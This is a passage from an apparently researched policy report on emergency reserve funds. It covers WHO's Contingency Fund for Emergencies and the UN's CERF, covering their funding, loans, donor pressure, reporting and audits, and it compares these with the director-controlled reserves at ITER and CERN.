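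WHO replied that the $100 million target had "proved to be unrealistic" and that nobody had made clear whether it was a minimum balance. The Secretariat's own 2015 proposal, however, had called for "a minimum balance of US$ 100 million". WHO now preferred a minimum tied to average yearly releases, backed by guarantees or money on call. Releases averaged about $56 million a year across 2022, 2024 and 2025, still nearly three times what the fund held at the start of 2026. But if WHO releases less because the fund is short of money, the average falls and so does the target.

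### The balance in late 2026

By 16 November 2026, donors had given or pledged $19.5 million for the year, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*, almost twice the total for 2025. Norway gave $5.4 million, Germany resumed its contributions with $2.3 million, and an anonymous contributor gave $2.0 million. The total is still well below the yearly average of $32 million since 2015.

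Contributions and pledges to the fund rose little while the Ebola epidemic was spreading in Congo. They had already passed $17 million by mid-July and grew by at most $2.5 million over the next four months.

WHO released more than $10 million in the first half of the year, and its *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026) described the balance as "critically low". WHO's most recent releases, between September and mid-November, totalled about $2.2 million. Starting from $19.5 million, this suggests a balance of about $27 million in mid-November. The figure would be higher if offices had repaid loans and lower if WHO had made other releases over the summer. Either way, the fund has probably grown a little since January, mainly because WHO has spent sparingly.

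### CERF and its billion-dollar target

In 2016, the UN set CERF a funding target of $1 billion a year. CERF expected to receive about $400 million in 2025, its lowest income in a decade. Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, called the decline "an operational emergency", according to Global Issues' *UN seeks $1 billion for ‘first-responder fund’ in emergencies* (2025).

CERF holds a conference each December at which governments pledge money for the next year. Forty donors pledged just over $300 million for 2026, according to CERF's *UN calls for stepped-up commitments to global emergency fund* (2025), compared with about $351 million a year earlier. Donors usually give more after the conference. By 2 October 2026, CERF had allocated $483 million for the year, according to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026). That is far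 more than the December pledges, so CERF must have received later gifts or carried money over from 2025, but it is less than half of the target with three quarters of the year gone.

CERF has received money from 135 member states and observers since its creation, a much broader donor base than the CFE's. But its five largest donors, the United Kingdom, Sweden, the Netherlands, Germany and Norway, have provided almost $7 billion, equal to more than two thirds of all it has allocated. Their contributions can change quickly, as a list of its main donors from April 2026 shows (CERF).

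| Donor | All of 2025 | 2026, paid or pledged by April |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | $71.5 million | $8.2 million |
| United Kingdom | $68.0 million | Not among the top ten |
| Germany | $52.6 million | $11.9 million |
| Norway | $41.9 million | $44.0 million |
| Denmark | $36.2 million | $30.2 million |
| United States | Not among the top nine | $50.0 million |

Some of these governments may have announced their contributions later in the year, so the table may exaggerate the cuts. It still shows why CERF finds it hard to plan, since in April the fund could not count on three donors that had provided $192 million the year before.

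CERF also faces more demand when governments cut their own aid programmes, because donors then neglect more long-running crises. In 2025 it disbursed $212 million, more than half of its projected income, to 18 such crises. This money comes from the same donations that CERF uses for sudden disasters.

### Repaying a CERF loan

Recipients do not repay CERF grants, so CERF has to replace the money with new donations. Only its $30 million loan facility is a revolving fund. CERF reserves these loans for cases when donors have committed money but cannot pay it out immediately.

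For example, an agency that has been promised $5 million for famine relief can show CERF the pledge, borrow the money and start work. When the donor pays, the agency repays CERF the $5 million before spending anything on new activities. CERF can then lend the money to another agency.

If the donor pays late, CERF has less to lend in the meantime. A single overdue loan of $10 million would tie up a third of the facility. If the donor never pays, the agency still owes the money and has to find it elsewhere in its budget or ask for more time. WHO can forgive a loan from the CFE more easily, because the borrower is one of its own offices, but doing so permanently shrinks the fund.

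CERF reduces the risk of default by asking for evidence of pledges, but this also steers its loans towards crises that already have donors. If it lent freely to neglected crises, it would soon have little left to lend, which is largely why the UN added grants in 2005.

### Whether CERF money attracts other donors

CERF's supporters argue that its grants bring in further aid. Lisa Dellmuth, a political scientist at Stockholm University, tested this in a 2026 study by comparing CERF's allocations with the humanitarian aid that individual governments gave to the same countries. She found that governments gave more to a country after CERF had done so. The donors were members of the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of mostly Western governments, according to *Pooled funds catalyse funding* (2026), a brief from the Stockholm Environment Institute.

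The result could also arise if a worsening famine attracts money from everyone and CERF pays first only because it is quick. The study tries to rule this out by controlling for humanitarian need, conflict, trade, economic development and other multilateral aid. It also controls for fixed differences between donors and between recipient countries, such as a former colonial tie. The result held in all these tests and did not depend on the donor's size.

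These checks make the finding more credible, but they don't fully answer the objection. Fixed differences between countries can't account for a sudden flood, and measures of need often lag behind what officials in the country already know. If CERF and a donor government both respond to the same field report, CERF's money will arrive first even if it has no influence on the donor.

Dellmuth and Rost's *How United Nations humanitarian funds can unlock more aid* adds a case that shows more directly how a CERF allocation might prompt a donor to give. When Sweden announced contributions for the famine in Somalia in 2017, it explicitly mentioned CERF's funding, so Swedish officials evidently knew about CERF's decision. Because they revise their aid decisions several times a year, they can learn of an allocation in time to respond to it, though Sweden might have contributed anyway.

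Nicolas Rost, who co-wrote both the article and the brief, is CERF's head of programme. Dellmuth is the sole author of the study, but the wider claims warrant some care. For example, the article reports that almost all country teams say a CERF grant helps them raise other money, but those teams receive the grants and have good reason to be positive. The article also gives the direction of the study's main effect but not its size, so readers can't tell from it how many extra dollars follow each dollar from CERF.

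Even a large effect might not increase total aid. The brief suggests that CERF influences where governments send scarce money, so more money for Somalia could mean less for Chad. The extra money also goes to the country, not back to CERF. The finding matters more for a fund that lends, because an early release that persuades donors to support an appeal also makes repayment more likely.

### Restraint without a vote

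A government that dislikes how an agency head uses an emergency fund can stop contributing to it without winning a majority, proposing a resolution or giving a reason. The fund continues to exist and the head keeps the power to release money, but after a year or two little is left.

Like the emergency funds, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, UNRWA, depends on voluntary gifts, and it can lose them even when most governments vote to support it. The General Assembly renewed its mandate with overwhelming support, but the United States, its largest donor, had stopped paying in January 2024, when Israel alleged that around twelve of the agency's employees had joined the attack of 7 October 2023. Sweden later stopped its funding too, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief says UN agency for Palestinian refugees nearing breaking point*. Other large donors paused their payments during an investigation,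 and most have resumed them.

The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 are harder to read as a judgement on anyone, because a finance ministry looking for savings may cut a contingency fund without having any opinion of the official who runs it. According to *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025), UN response plans were on course to end 2025 with less than half the money they had received in 2022, or about the 2016 level after inflation. GPPi's *The Perfect Storm* (2026) links the European cuts partly to defence spending, which rose as the United States became less committed to protecting Europe.

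The fall in contributions to the CFE was larger than that general decline, at 87% between 2022 and 2025, or 65% without the American gift. Germany gave the CFE almost nothing in 2025 but still gave CERF $52.6 million, so it had not lost interest in emergency reserves altogether. It may have had doubts about WHO, or it may have found a gift to a reserve easier to cut than a programme with named beneficiaries. The figures don't show the reason. WHO may not know it either, and so may not know what, if anything, it should change.

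American policy is the clearest case of deliberate pressure. The United States has left WHO and does not appear among the CFE's donors for 2026, yet by April it was CERF's largest donor. In late 2025 it pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work in 17 countries. Devex's *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises* reports that much of this money was to pass through pooled funds managed by Fletcher, so WFP, UNICEF and the UN refugee agency would have to compete for it. *Further Details on US $2 billion contribution to UN Programs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the State Department told UN agencies to "adapt, shrink, or die". allAfrica's *Who Should Run Pooled Funds?* reports that another $1.8 billion followed in 2026 and that some aid workers doubted whether OCHA should control so much money.

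A large donor can reshape an organisation by giving money as well as by withholding it. The pledge gave the Emergency Relief Coordinator more power relative to the big agencies, but also made him more dependent on one government, which had chosen the countries in advance.

This kind of control is hard to evade, and it gives an agency head who expects to ask for money every year a strong reason to spend it well and explain the results. Governments may also be more willing to give an official wide discretion if they can stop paying whenever they like. That may be part of why WHO's members argued so little in 2015 about letting the Director-General spend without prior approval.

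But withholding contributions is a poor way to correct a particular mistake. The disputed money has already been released, and the cut leaves less for the next emergency, usually in a country that had nothing to do with the dispute. It also gives wealthier countries more power. Three countries provided 63% of the CFE's money in its first eleven years, while most of WHO's members gave nothing and so had nothing to withhold.

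The damage can also take years to appear. WHO cut the staff of its emergency teams after the financial crisis of 2008, and the committee that oversees its emergencies programme believes WHO suffered the consequences during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. Cullinan reports that the same committee is deeply concerned about the new cuts. The programme was $553 million short in 2024 and 2025, and WHO's regional emergency workforce in the eastern Mediterranean has shrunk by half. Refilling the CFE would not restore that workforce, since the fund cannot pay for permanent staff.

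### Steadier ways to pay

The Center for Global Development has proposed that donors pay for long-running, predictable crises through a common multi-year replenishment, so that CERF could keep more of its money for sudden events. A similar commitment for the CFE would need to raise about $41 million a year to match the fund's recent use. Raising this through members' assessed contributions instead would increase them by roughly 9% from their 2020 level.

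Governments might agree more easily to a mixture of assessed and voluntary contributions. Assessed contributions could guarantee a small minimum, perhaps the $20 million that WHO once expected one serious emergency to cost, and voluntary gifts could pay for the rest. The head would then always be able to start a response. Donors could still limit the size of the response, but no single government could empty the fund by declining to contribute. Some governments may not want to give up that power.

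## What is reported and checked afterwards

A government deciding whether to give to a contingency fund again needs to know how the agency spent its last contribution. Since no member approved the expense beforehand, the government relies on later checks. In a report, the people who spent the money account for it, while in an audit someone else compares their account with the contracts, invoices and rules. Approval after the fact goes further, because the members vote to accept an expense and pay for it.

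Of the three main arrangements, only the UN Secretary-General's authority requires members to vote afterwards to fund the spending. Donors have already paid for whatever WHO releases from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies or the Emergency Relief Coordinator releases from the Central Emergency Response Fund. Members can read about these releases and criticise them, but their disapproval does not undo them.

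### The CFE's deadlines

WHO opens a separate account, called an award, for each emergency. The deadlines in WHO's manual run from the day the award ends. For an award that ran from 1 March to 31 May, they would fall on these dates.

| Date | What is due | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June | Interim financial report | Fund manager |
| 30 June | Narrative report on the use and effect of the money | Incident manager |
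| 31 August | Final financial report and return of unspent money | Fund manager |
| May of the next year | WHO's annual accounts, for the Health Assembly | Finance department |

The fund manager takes the figures from WHO's accounting system and sends them to the incident manager to check. The interim report comes with a request to settle open orders, which are those the office has set money aside for but not yet paid. After three months WHO closes any that remain and returns the unspent money to the CFE. The fund's balance has been low, and a few hundred thousand dollars left in a country office could have paid for the start of another response.

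The Assembly would see these accounts 14 months after the release. They cover the whole organisation, and a release of $500,000 is too small to stand out in the 104 pages of WHO's *Audited financial statements 2025*. Members who want to follow a single emergency have to use the fund's website and its annual report. WHO's internal auditors can also examine CFE spending, and they send the Assembly a yearly summary of all their work, such as the *Report of the Internal Auditor* (2025).

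### CERF's deadlines

Under the United Nations' 2010 rules, since replaced, each agency had to send the UN's Controller a preliminary account of its grants by 15 February and a final one by 30 June. A senior finance official had to certify both accounts, which showed the position on the previous 31 December.

These dates follow the calendar regardless of the crisis. A grant paid on 10 January would first appear in a certified account 13 months later, while one paid on 10 December would appear after nine weeks, early in a six-month project. For rapid response grants, the letter between the Coordinator and the agency also set mid-year reporting requirements.

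Agencies returned part of their unspent money with the first account and the rest with the final one. If an agency kept unspent money, used a grant for something else or failed to report, the Coordinator could suspend further funding to it. The rules left this to the Coordinator's judgement, and suspending a large agency would be hard. If WFP lost access to CERF, people waiting for food after the next flood would suffer much of the harm. The threat of suspension is more useful for getting late reports from agencies than for punishing serious misuse.

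Agencies also describe what they did with the money, and the UN's coordinator in the country combines these descriptions into one narrative report. The Secretary-General then reports to the General Assembly on the fund as a whole. The report for 2015, the United Nations' *Central Emergency Response Fund* (2016), came out on 15 August 2016, six weeks after the agencies' final accounts were due. The United Nations report for 2023 breaks allocations down by type of emergency, sector, region and agency.

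Two further checks come from outside the UN's normal hierarchy. The Secretary-General appoints an Advisory Group of up to 18 independent experts to examine the fund's performance, and the Coordinator commissions independent evaluations. The official under examination is involved in both, since the group sends its advice through the Coordinator, who also decides when most evaluations are needed. The General Assembly can order an evaluation itself, as it did for the fund's first five years.

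### The Secretary-General's report and request for money

The Secretary-General must report all his commitments, and explain the circumstances, to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) and the General Assembly, along with his supplementary estimates. Kofi Annan's 1999 report, for example, listed envoys and missions with a sum beside each.

Here too, members see the full account late. ACABQ (2025) refers to its separate comments on the UN's 2024 budget performance, which it prepared for the Assembly session that opened in September 2025.

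The Working Capital Fund advances the cash. If the General Assembly refused to repay it, the fund would stay short by that amount and the UN would have to cut something else. The Assembly did not refuse even in 2014, when the Secretary-General had exceeded his ceiling.

### What can still change once the money is gone

A report can lead to the return of unspent money and give donors a reason to stop contributing. Auditors can also identify money to recover, staff to discipline and procedures to replace, but the head of the agency decides whether to act on their recommendations.

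A vote held after the money is spent mainly affects later spending. ACABQ's complaint in the 1990s about recurring missions recovered no money, but it led the UN to move many of them into the regular budget. The Secretary-General could not easily ignore the complaint because he had to ask the members for money. A similar complaint about the CFE would have an effect only if donors acted on it.

### What UN auditors found about CERF

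The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), its internal auditor, assessed the risks in the UN's general trust funds. CERF was the largest fund it examined. According to CERF (2012), OIOS saw a particular risk in funds that depend heavily on outside partners to do the work, which in CERF's case are the UN agencies and the charities they pay.

Several reviewers wanted closer monitoring. The evaluators of CERF's first five years were largely positive, according to United Nations' *Central Emergency Response Fund* (2011), but they recommended giving the humanitarian coordinator in each country a formal mandate to monitor how agencies carried out their projects. The CERF secretariat "partially accepted" this recommendation. OIOS (2013) asked OCHA for clear performance reporting, monitoring of how recipients used the money and a method for judging whether projects worked, both for CERF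 and for OCHA's country-based pooled funds, which each collect donations for a single country. An evaluation for WFP, one of the main recipients, also recommended better and more useful monitoring and reporting.

OCHA responded very differently for the two kinds of fund. For the country funds, it made an online system compulsory for every stage of a grant and introduced a framework for judging performance (United Nations, 2016). For CERF, it added standard wording to the Coordinator's allocation letters to remind agencies of their responsibilities. Much of the difference is probably because CERF's recipients have their own governing bodies and auditors. Under the 2010 rules, they followed their own audit procedures and had to tell the Coordinator only about findings that specifically concerned CERF money.

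OIOS's *Audit of the management of the Central Emergency Response Fund* (2015) rated the fund "partially satisfactory". The auditors made two important recommendations and no critical ones, and OCHA has since carried out both. That is a good result compared with OIOS's *Audit of the Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs Managing Agent* (2014), which concerned a country fund in Somalia. That audit gave a rating of "unsatisfactory" and made three critical recommendations and five important ones. OCHA carried out all the critical recommendations and four of the important ones.

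The 2015 rating is about how OCHA managed CERF, so it is weaker evidence of how well agencies spent the grants. To check that, auditors have to examine the funded activities in the field. OIOS's *Joint internal audit of the management of activities* (2017) reports that internal auditors from different organisations did this together in Ethiopia and made one important recommendation. Working jointly helps because no single auditor can examine the whole funding chain, but this audit covered only one country.

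Auditors have since examined the country funds again. OIOS's *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025) contains six important recommendations, and OIOS lists none of them as carried out so far.

### What the Advisory Group achieved

In *Letter dated 28 December 2010 from the Secretary-General*, Ban (2011) passed on the findings of an Advisory Group meeting held in Geneva in November 2010. The group learned that the CERF secretariat and its partners had carried out 26 of the 33 recommendations from an earlier evaluation and rejected one. Four of the remaining six concerned the fund's running costs and needed agreement elsewhere in the UN.

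The group also noticed that CERF's loan facility, meant to hold $50 million, had grown to $75 million through interest because agencies had built up their own reserves and seldom needed to borrow. The group asked for a review, and the facility has since shrunk.

At the same meeting, the group asked how long CERF money took to reach UN agencies and then the charities working for them. CERF later published the average times for the second step, which were long. The group could request this figure, which the secretariat had little reason to volunteer, though it could not order agencies to pay their partners sooner.

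### What WHO's oversight committee has said about the CFE

WHO's emergency work has a comparable panel, the Independent Oversight and Advisory Committee, set up in 2016. It has up to 12 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They advise the Director-General and report to the Health Assembly every year, again through the head of the organisation they oversee. WHO lists 16 field visits by the committee between 2016 and early 2025, including one to Congo in 2019 during the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, which used so much of the CFE's money.

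The committee's report for the year to April 2024, WHO's *Comité Independiente de Asesoramiento y Supervisión para el Programa de Emergencias Sanitarias* (2024), shows what the fund paid for in 2023:

| Type of emergency | Number | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Complex emergencies, such as wars | 6 | $42 million |
| Natural disasters | 7 | $22 million |
| Disease outbreaks | 9 | $15 million |

Less than a fifth of the money went to disease outbreaks, although WHO's members had created the fund because of one. The rules allow this because they cover any emergency with consequences for health, but donors may have had something very different in mind in 2015. The committee gave the figures without commenting on how the money was divided. It noted that WHO had released $79 million and received $34 million, and said it would keep monitoring both.

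The committee also recorded that WHO gave the worldwide dengue outbreak its highest grade in December 2023, and that the executive director of the emergencies programme approved $5.5 million for it in March 2024. By then, the three months that the CFE now normally pays for were nearly over. WHO may have had a good reason for the timing, such as a sudden rise in cases, which by the end of March were about three and a half times the level of a year earlier. The report doesn't explain the timing, and the committee's recommendation on dengue was about maps of risk areas and help for countries.

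More recently, the committee has worried about who controls the money. Nithin Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, described its latest findings in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (2026). The committee was "particularly concerned" that WHO was giving regional directors increasing authority over decisions, staff and budgets in emergencies. It also objected that WHO had lowered the rank of the executive director, whom the Director-General now appoints directly. Two years earlier, the committee had welcomed the previous executive director's promotion to deputy director-general.

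The change matters for the CFE because the executive director approves releases above $500,000. A lower-ranking official chosen personally by the Director-General may find it harder to refuse a request the Director-General supports.

According to Ramakrishnan, governments at the May 2026 Assembly paid little attention to any of this, and many spoke instead about the shortage of money in the CFE. This kind of oversight works only if members use it, and they find it easier to discuss how much money a fund has than who should control it.

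More reviews would not necessarily help. The committee heard in 2024 that WHO's work in long-running crises had already undergone numerous operational reviews, audits and evaluations. These added to the emergency teams' workload, and the committee saw no evidence that WHO was using them to correct the weaknesses found. The Director-General does report on what has been done about the committee's own advice, as in WHO's *Status of implementation of the recommendations* (2024), but the committee has complained repeatedly about short staff contracts since 2016.

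### A contract approved four months late

WHO's emergency buying in 2020 is a documented case of spending first and approving later. It did not involve the CFE, but officials were under the same pressure to act before the paperwork was ready. WHO bought $866.72 million of medical supplies and materials that year, 90% of it through emergency procurement, according to Devex's *Audit flags weaknesses in WHO emergency procurement during COVID-19*.

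A consultancy firm helped WHO buy protective equipment at a cost of $2.53 million without proper approval. Officials approved the arrangement four months later, when refusing would have meant not paying the firm for work it had already done. WHO's External Auditor also found a conflict of interest, because the firm was assisting a supplier as well as WHO.

The finding had modest public consequences. The auditor published it and told the Health Assembly about the problems with consultants. About a dozen pages of the audit report cover procurement, but none of the report's six main recommendations do. WHO also received an unqualified, or "clean", opinion on its accounts for the year, meaning that the auditor considered the financial statements fair. An agency can receive such an opinion despite a bad contract if it records the payment correctly. WHO's *External and internal audit recommendations*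 (2023) later presented the agency's run of clean opinions as confirming a "commitment to continuous improvement", but such opinions cannot show that.

WHO had been slow to act on earlier advice. At the end of 2020, 32 recommendations from external audits were outstanding, and the auditor judged that WHO had carried out only one of them. The list left out recommendations completed in earlier years, so it understates WHO's overall record. The auditor also found delays in investigating fraud and other misconduct, and in disciplining staff after investigators had confirmed the allegations. Officials have less reason to follow spending rules in an emergency if any penalty is likely to come years later.

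The audit of WHO's office in Iraq found that the office relied entirely on reports from the outside organisations it paid. The auditor found no site visits or spot checks for any of the purchase orders the office had supplied. A report can arrive on time and meet every formal requirement even if nobody has checked that the work took place.

### Narrative reports that also raise money

The incident manager's narrative report to WHO accounts for the use and effect of a CFE release and supplies material for publicity. According to the manual, the manager should therefore provide high-resolution photographs and human-interest stories. WHO draws on these reports for the fund's annual report, which is meant to present "a compelling case to provide further funding".

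WHO's reason is that the CFE depends on donations, and the annual report has to show donors that the fund is effective and good value for money. Asking busy staff for one document instead of two is also more practical. An incident manager might put off a report that would only be filed, but take more care over one that could help raise money for the next response.

The arrangement gives the writer good reason to leave out failures. Suppose a team spent $200,000 on protective suits that arrived after the outbreak was over. Anyone planning the next response would benefit greatly from knowing this, but including it would not help raise money. The incident manager may need the CFE again within months, and the report goes to the executive director, who approves the larger releases. A writer can produce a misleading report without lying, by describing the clinics that opened on time and leaving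 out the suits.

The fund's publications mix reporting with fundraising. WHO's update for the first half of 2026 lists 12 emergencies that received money and then appeals for "continued support". Ramakrishnan complains that WHO's wider emergency reporting gives the quantities WHO supplied but not how much countries needed. One document counts more than 5 million mpox vaccine doses delivered, while another mentions 1.9 million secured through the same scheme, with no explanation of how the figures are related. Poor coordination between departments could account for that as easily as a wish to impress donors.

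The risk that incident managers will make their work look better than it was mostly affects claims about results. They cannot improve the financial figures, which come from the accounting system and can be audited. The amounts in the annual report are therefore more reliable than its account of what the money achieved.

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) also needs donations, which gives it a reason to withhold embarrassing facts. Members of its independent Advisory Group agreed in 2010 to do more to raise the fund's profile in their own countries, so the experts who examined it were also helping to promote it. Yet after an outside panel asked for figures on how slowly agencies paid their partners, CERF published them.

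WHO could get more candour from its incident managers by separating reports of what went wrong from fundraising material. Managers could send a short account of the problems to the oversight committee, which does not decide on future releases, and send the photographs and stories to fundraising staff. This would mean slightly more work for them during an emergency, and some of the criticism might become public and put donors off.

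## Reserves controlled by the directors of international research laboratories

WHO and the Emergency Relief Coordinator spend their reserves on disasters that affect other people. The director of an international laboratory usually needs a reserve for the laboratory's own problems, such as a failed magnet, a part that does not fit, or electricity that costs more than budgeted. The director may be partly to blame for these expenses, as no relief official is for an earthquake. A laboratory can also save money by working more slowly, but an epidemic spreads even when there is no money to fight it. Members therefore have less reason to let a laboratory's director spend without prior approval and explain afterwards.

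ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, set up a reserve controlled by its Director-General in 2015. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has no such fund, and its Director-General covers unexpected costs mainly by moving money within the budget.

### Why ITER created a reserve

ITER has seven members: China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU covers 45.46% of the construction cost, and the other members cover 9.09% each. They pay much of this in kind, through domestic agencies that order parts of the machine from industry and deliver them to the site. In 2024 the members contributed €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind, according to the ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025).

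The members agreed in advance what each part is worth, and a member that supplies a part earns that much credit regardless of what the part costs to make. Suppose headquarters changes the design of a component that a Korean factory has already started, and the change costs €5 million. A Director-General with no money for such changes could order this one but not pay for it. Korea's agency would have to find the money without earning any more credit, even if the real problem was a part from Japan. It would have good reason to argue that someone else should pay, and the dispute would delay the machine.

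A 2013 management assessment criticised ITER for rising costs, unrealistic schedules, and a lack of transparency and coherent management, according to a presentation by Bernard Bigot, a former head of France's atomic energy authority (Bigot, 2015). Bigot agreed to become Director-General only if the post carried full authority over the project. The ITER Council, which governs the project, appointed him and endorsed his plan at a one-day meeting on 5 March 2015 (ITER Organization, *Extraordinary ITER Council appoints new Director-General*, 2015). By June, the ITER Organization (2015) was listing a reserve fund among the reforms under way.

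Bigot described the fund as "under DG's control" and listed it alongside his new authority to take technical decisions, and each power would have been much weaker without the other.

### How ITER's fund works

The Director-General approves each payment after consulting the Executive Project Board, which Bigot's reform created to speed up decisions across the project. The Council controls the fund through its rules and the annual budget, which supplies the money, but doesn't vote on individual payments.

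A domestic agency can receive its money in three ways. In the Korean example, ITER could pay the agency €5 million, or Korea could pay €5 million less towards the next budget. Some members may be unable to accept either, so ITER can also count the sum towards the parts they owe. By the end of 2024, credits towards parts made up only €12.1 million of the €265.5 million ITER had paid or credited.

In 2024 the ITER Council endorsed a plan to replace the original fund with two reserves. The Management Reserve covers headquarters' own work. The Domestic Agency Reserve Fund covers only changes that affect the agencies' work and that headquarters orders or agrees to. The ITER Organization's figures for the second fund include what the original fund had already allocated to the agencies.

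| Domestic Agency Reserve Fund, end of 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned total | €727.3 million |
| Promised to the agencies so far | €367.6 million |
| Paid or credited so far | €265.5 million |
| Promised but still unpaid | €102.2 million |
| Left in the budget for payments | €68.5 million |

The €727.3 million overstates what the Director-General could spend quickly. About half of it was for future changes, under a plan that the members' national authorities still had to approve. The fund is partly cash and partly authority to make commitments. The money left for payments did not cover existing commitments, so later budgets would have to supply about €34 million before the fund could pay for anything new. The budget also had room for only €1 million in further commitments. However, the Director-General approved several transfers between budget lines that year and could presumably have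 made more room the same way.

Members' regular contributions fund ITER's reserve, so ITER does not have to persuade donors to refill it. But members can still pay late. Russia paid €24.8 million of the €39.0 million requested for 2024 and ended the year €22.7 million behind. ITER could absorb this more easily than the UN can, because five other members had together paid about €84 million in advance.

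ITER also avoided the slow loss of value that affected the UN's ceilings by keeping the fund in its own unit of account, whose value in euros rises each year with European consumer prices. The 2024 rate was 5.4% higher than the 2023 rate, which added about €24 million to the value of the unpaid part. Indexing makes sense because the fund pays for manufacturing, which gets more expensive with inflation.

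### What the fund has and has not covered

ITER's reserve covers changes to the project's scope and design, so it mainly funds cost overruns. It paid out €39.8 million in 2024, less than 6% of ITER's payments that year. The budget held a separate €53.3 million for an insurance scheme covering parts that nobody has built before. This scheme is closer to an emergency reserve, though it is still limited to the machine.

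ITER has had many delays and overruns since the original fund was set up to limit them, but this is weak evidence against the fund. Repairs to sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and to its thermal shield interrupted assembly for nearly two years, and the 2024 plan postponed the first experiments. ITER Organization attributes the earlier delays to the COVID-19 pandemic and the difficulty of making such unusual parts, and dividing the costs more quickly would have solved neither problem. The fund may well have prevented other delays, which would not appear in the accounts.

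A board of seven auditors, one from each member, gave ITER's 2024 accounts a clean opinion and found reasonable assurance that the transactions were legal and regular. The board looked at ITER's internal controls to plan its work but gave no opinion on how well they worked. Like WHO's clean opinions, this one does not establish whether a design change was necessary or the agency's price was fair. Those questions are more important for a fund like this one, because an agency that knows headquarters will pay has less reason to keep the price of a change down.

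### What CERN's Director-General can do alone

CERN's members pay in Swiss francs, so its Director-General can redirect far more of the budget than ITER's can. The Director-General used to need approval for this, because CERN's *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, written in the 1950s, allowed transfers within the budget only with the authority of the Finance Committee, on which every member state has a seat.

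CERN's Financial Rules (2017) are much more permissive. They let the Director-General move money between activities within the approved total. The Director-General must justify a major move on scientific or technical grounds and report it to the Finance Committee and the Council, but does not need their consent.

Several other rules help in a bad year:

- CERN carries any overspending into the next year's budget.
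- It can cover a temporary shortage of cash with short-term bank loans or credit lines. Long-term loans need the Council's authorisation.
- If the Council has not adopted a budget when the year begins, the Director-General can keep operations going at the previous year's rate and pay for whatever is necessary to preserve CERN's assets.

Together, these rules serve some of the purposes of a contingency fund. But they provide no extra money, so the money for an unexpected repair has to come from another activity or from next year's budget.

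The Director-General has less freedom to sign contracts. Under the 2017 rules, the Finance Committee had to approve any contract above CHF 750,000, or above CHF 200,000 if CERN had not invited competing bids. Hartley, the head of CERN's procurement department, wrote in *Streamlined procurement now helps us all* that these thresholds dated from 1965 and that Swiss prices had risen fivefold since. In 2024 the Council doubled the first threshold to CHF 1.5 million and left the second unchanged.

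The second threshold probably matters more in an emergency, when only one firm may be able to supply a part in time. It is also low compared with similar organisations. *Proposed changes to the Procurement Rules*, by CERN's head of procurement (Lara, 2024), gives the equivalent limit as €1 million at ITER and €2 million for most contracts at the European Space Agency.

CERN has a quick way to get consent for urgent contracts. The Finance Committee's chair can declare a contract urgent if waiting for the next meeting would harm the laboratory. CERN then emails the proposal to the members' delegations, which have three working days to vote. A simple majority of the votes cast is enough, but more than half of the members must take part (at least 12 of the 23 in 2022). This is almost as fast as the first approval of a CERF grant. However, the email vote shortens only the last step of a full tender,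 which takes 9 to 12 months according to Lara. It also approves only the contract and adds no money to the budget.

### The collider accident of 2008

On 19 September 2008, nine days after CERN started the Large Hadron Collider, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused mechanical damage and a helium leak. By December, CERN planned to restart the machine and provide collision data in the summer of 2009 (CERN, 2008).

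An early estimate for fixing CERN's Large Hadron Collider was CHF 15 million for repairs and another CHF 10–20 million for spare parts. CERN's spokesman said the laboratory would pay from its existing budget and not ask its members for more, according to Swissinfo's *Big bill for Big Bang machine repair job*. The machine had cost about CHF 10 billion, so even the upper estimate was less than 0.4% of that. Members had an interest in the repair, and CERN's budget was flexible enough to start it without new contributions.

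CERN also needed a reserve of spare magnets. The accident affected some 50 of the collider's main magnets, and CERN could not have bought replacements in time because none were sold off the shelf. It had about 40 spares of one main type and 14 of another, a stock that *Magnets repair for 3-4 sectors* (Rossi, Fessia and Modena, 2009) describes as "barely sufficient". Some spares did not match the magnets they had to replace, and CERN had never considered an accident on this scale realistic. By July 2009, technicians had installed 37 spares and 16 repaired magnets in the tunnel, according to *LHC plans and schedule* (ATLAS e-News, 2009).

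A laboratory with a unique machine may get more protection from a stock of spare parts than from the same sum in cash, but a spare magnet is useless in any other emergency. WHO's fund, by contrast, does not pay for stockpiles, because WHO can usually find a supplier of medicines and protective equipment.

### Energy prices in 2022

Energy prices rose too much and for too long for CERN to handle the increase in the same way. In September 2022, managers warned the Council about the effect on the laboratory's accumulated deficit, according to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022). They also presented plans to run the accelerators 20% less in 2023, which they called a gesture of social responsibility. The electricity supplier, EDF, had asked CERN to begin its winter shutdown two weeks early. Members asked for a wider set of measures and postponed the decision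 to December.

CERN expected its costs to rise by 8.87% in 2023, with materials up by 14.99%. An existing rule limited the yearly increase in members' contributions to 2%, so for every CHF 100 of budget, nearly CHF 7 in extra costs would have to be covered another way. The Council's president had discussed the problem with each of the 23 member delegations, but they still disagreed over whether and when to pay more, according to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Tenth Session of the Council* (2022).

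The CERN Council first approved a "crisis levy" of 2.5% on staff members' basic salaries for 2023, with five days of extra leave in return. The Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Twelfth Session of the Council* (2023) records that members agreed to an additional CHF 73.8 million only in June 2023, nine months after the September 2022 meeting.

CERN could wait because it could run its machines less and carry a deficit forward. It had made similar savings before, when its income fell and it cut planned spending for 2011–2015 by CHF 343 million, partly by slowing research and the renewal of old equipment. Managers admitted that this increased the risk to all of the laboratory's activities but considered the risk acceptable. Paying for a crisis by saving on upkeep is dangerous because it makes another breakdown more likely.

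### What gives a director freedom to act

The two laboratories differ in who controls the spare money, how members pay and how quickly they can decide.

| | ITER | CERN |
|---|---|---|
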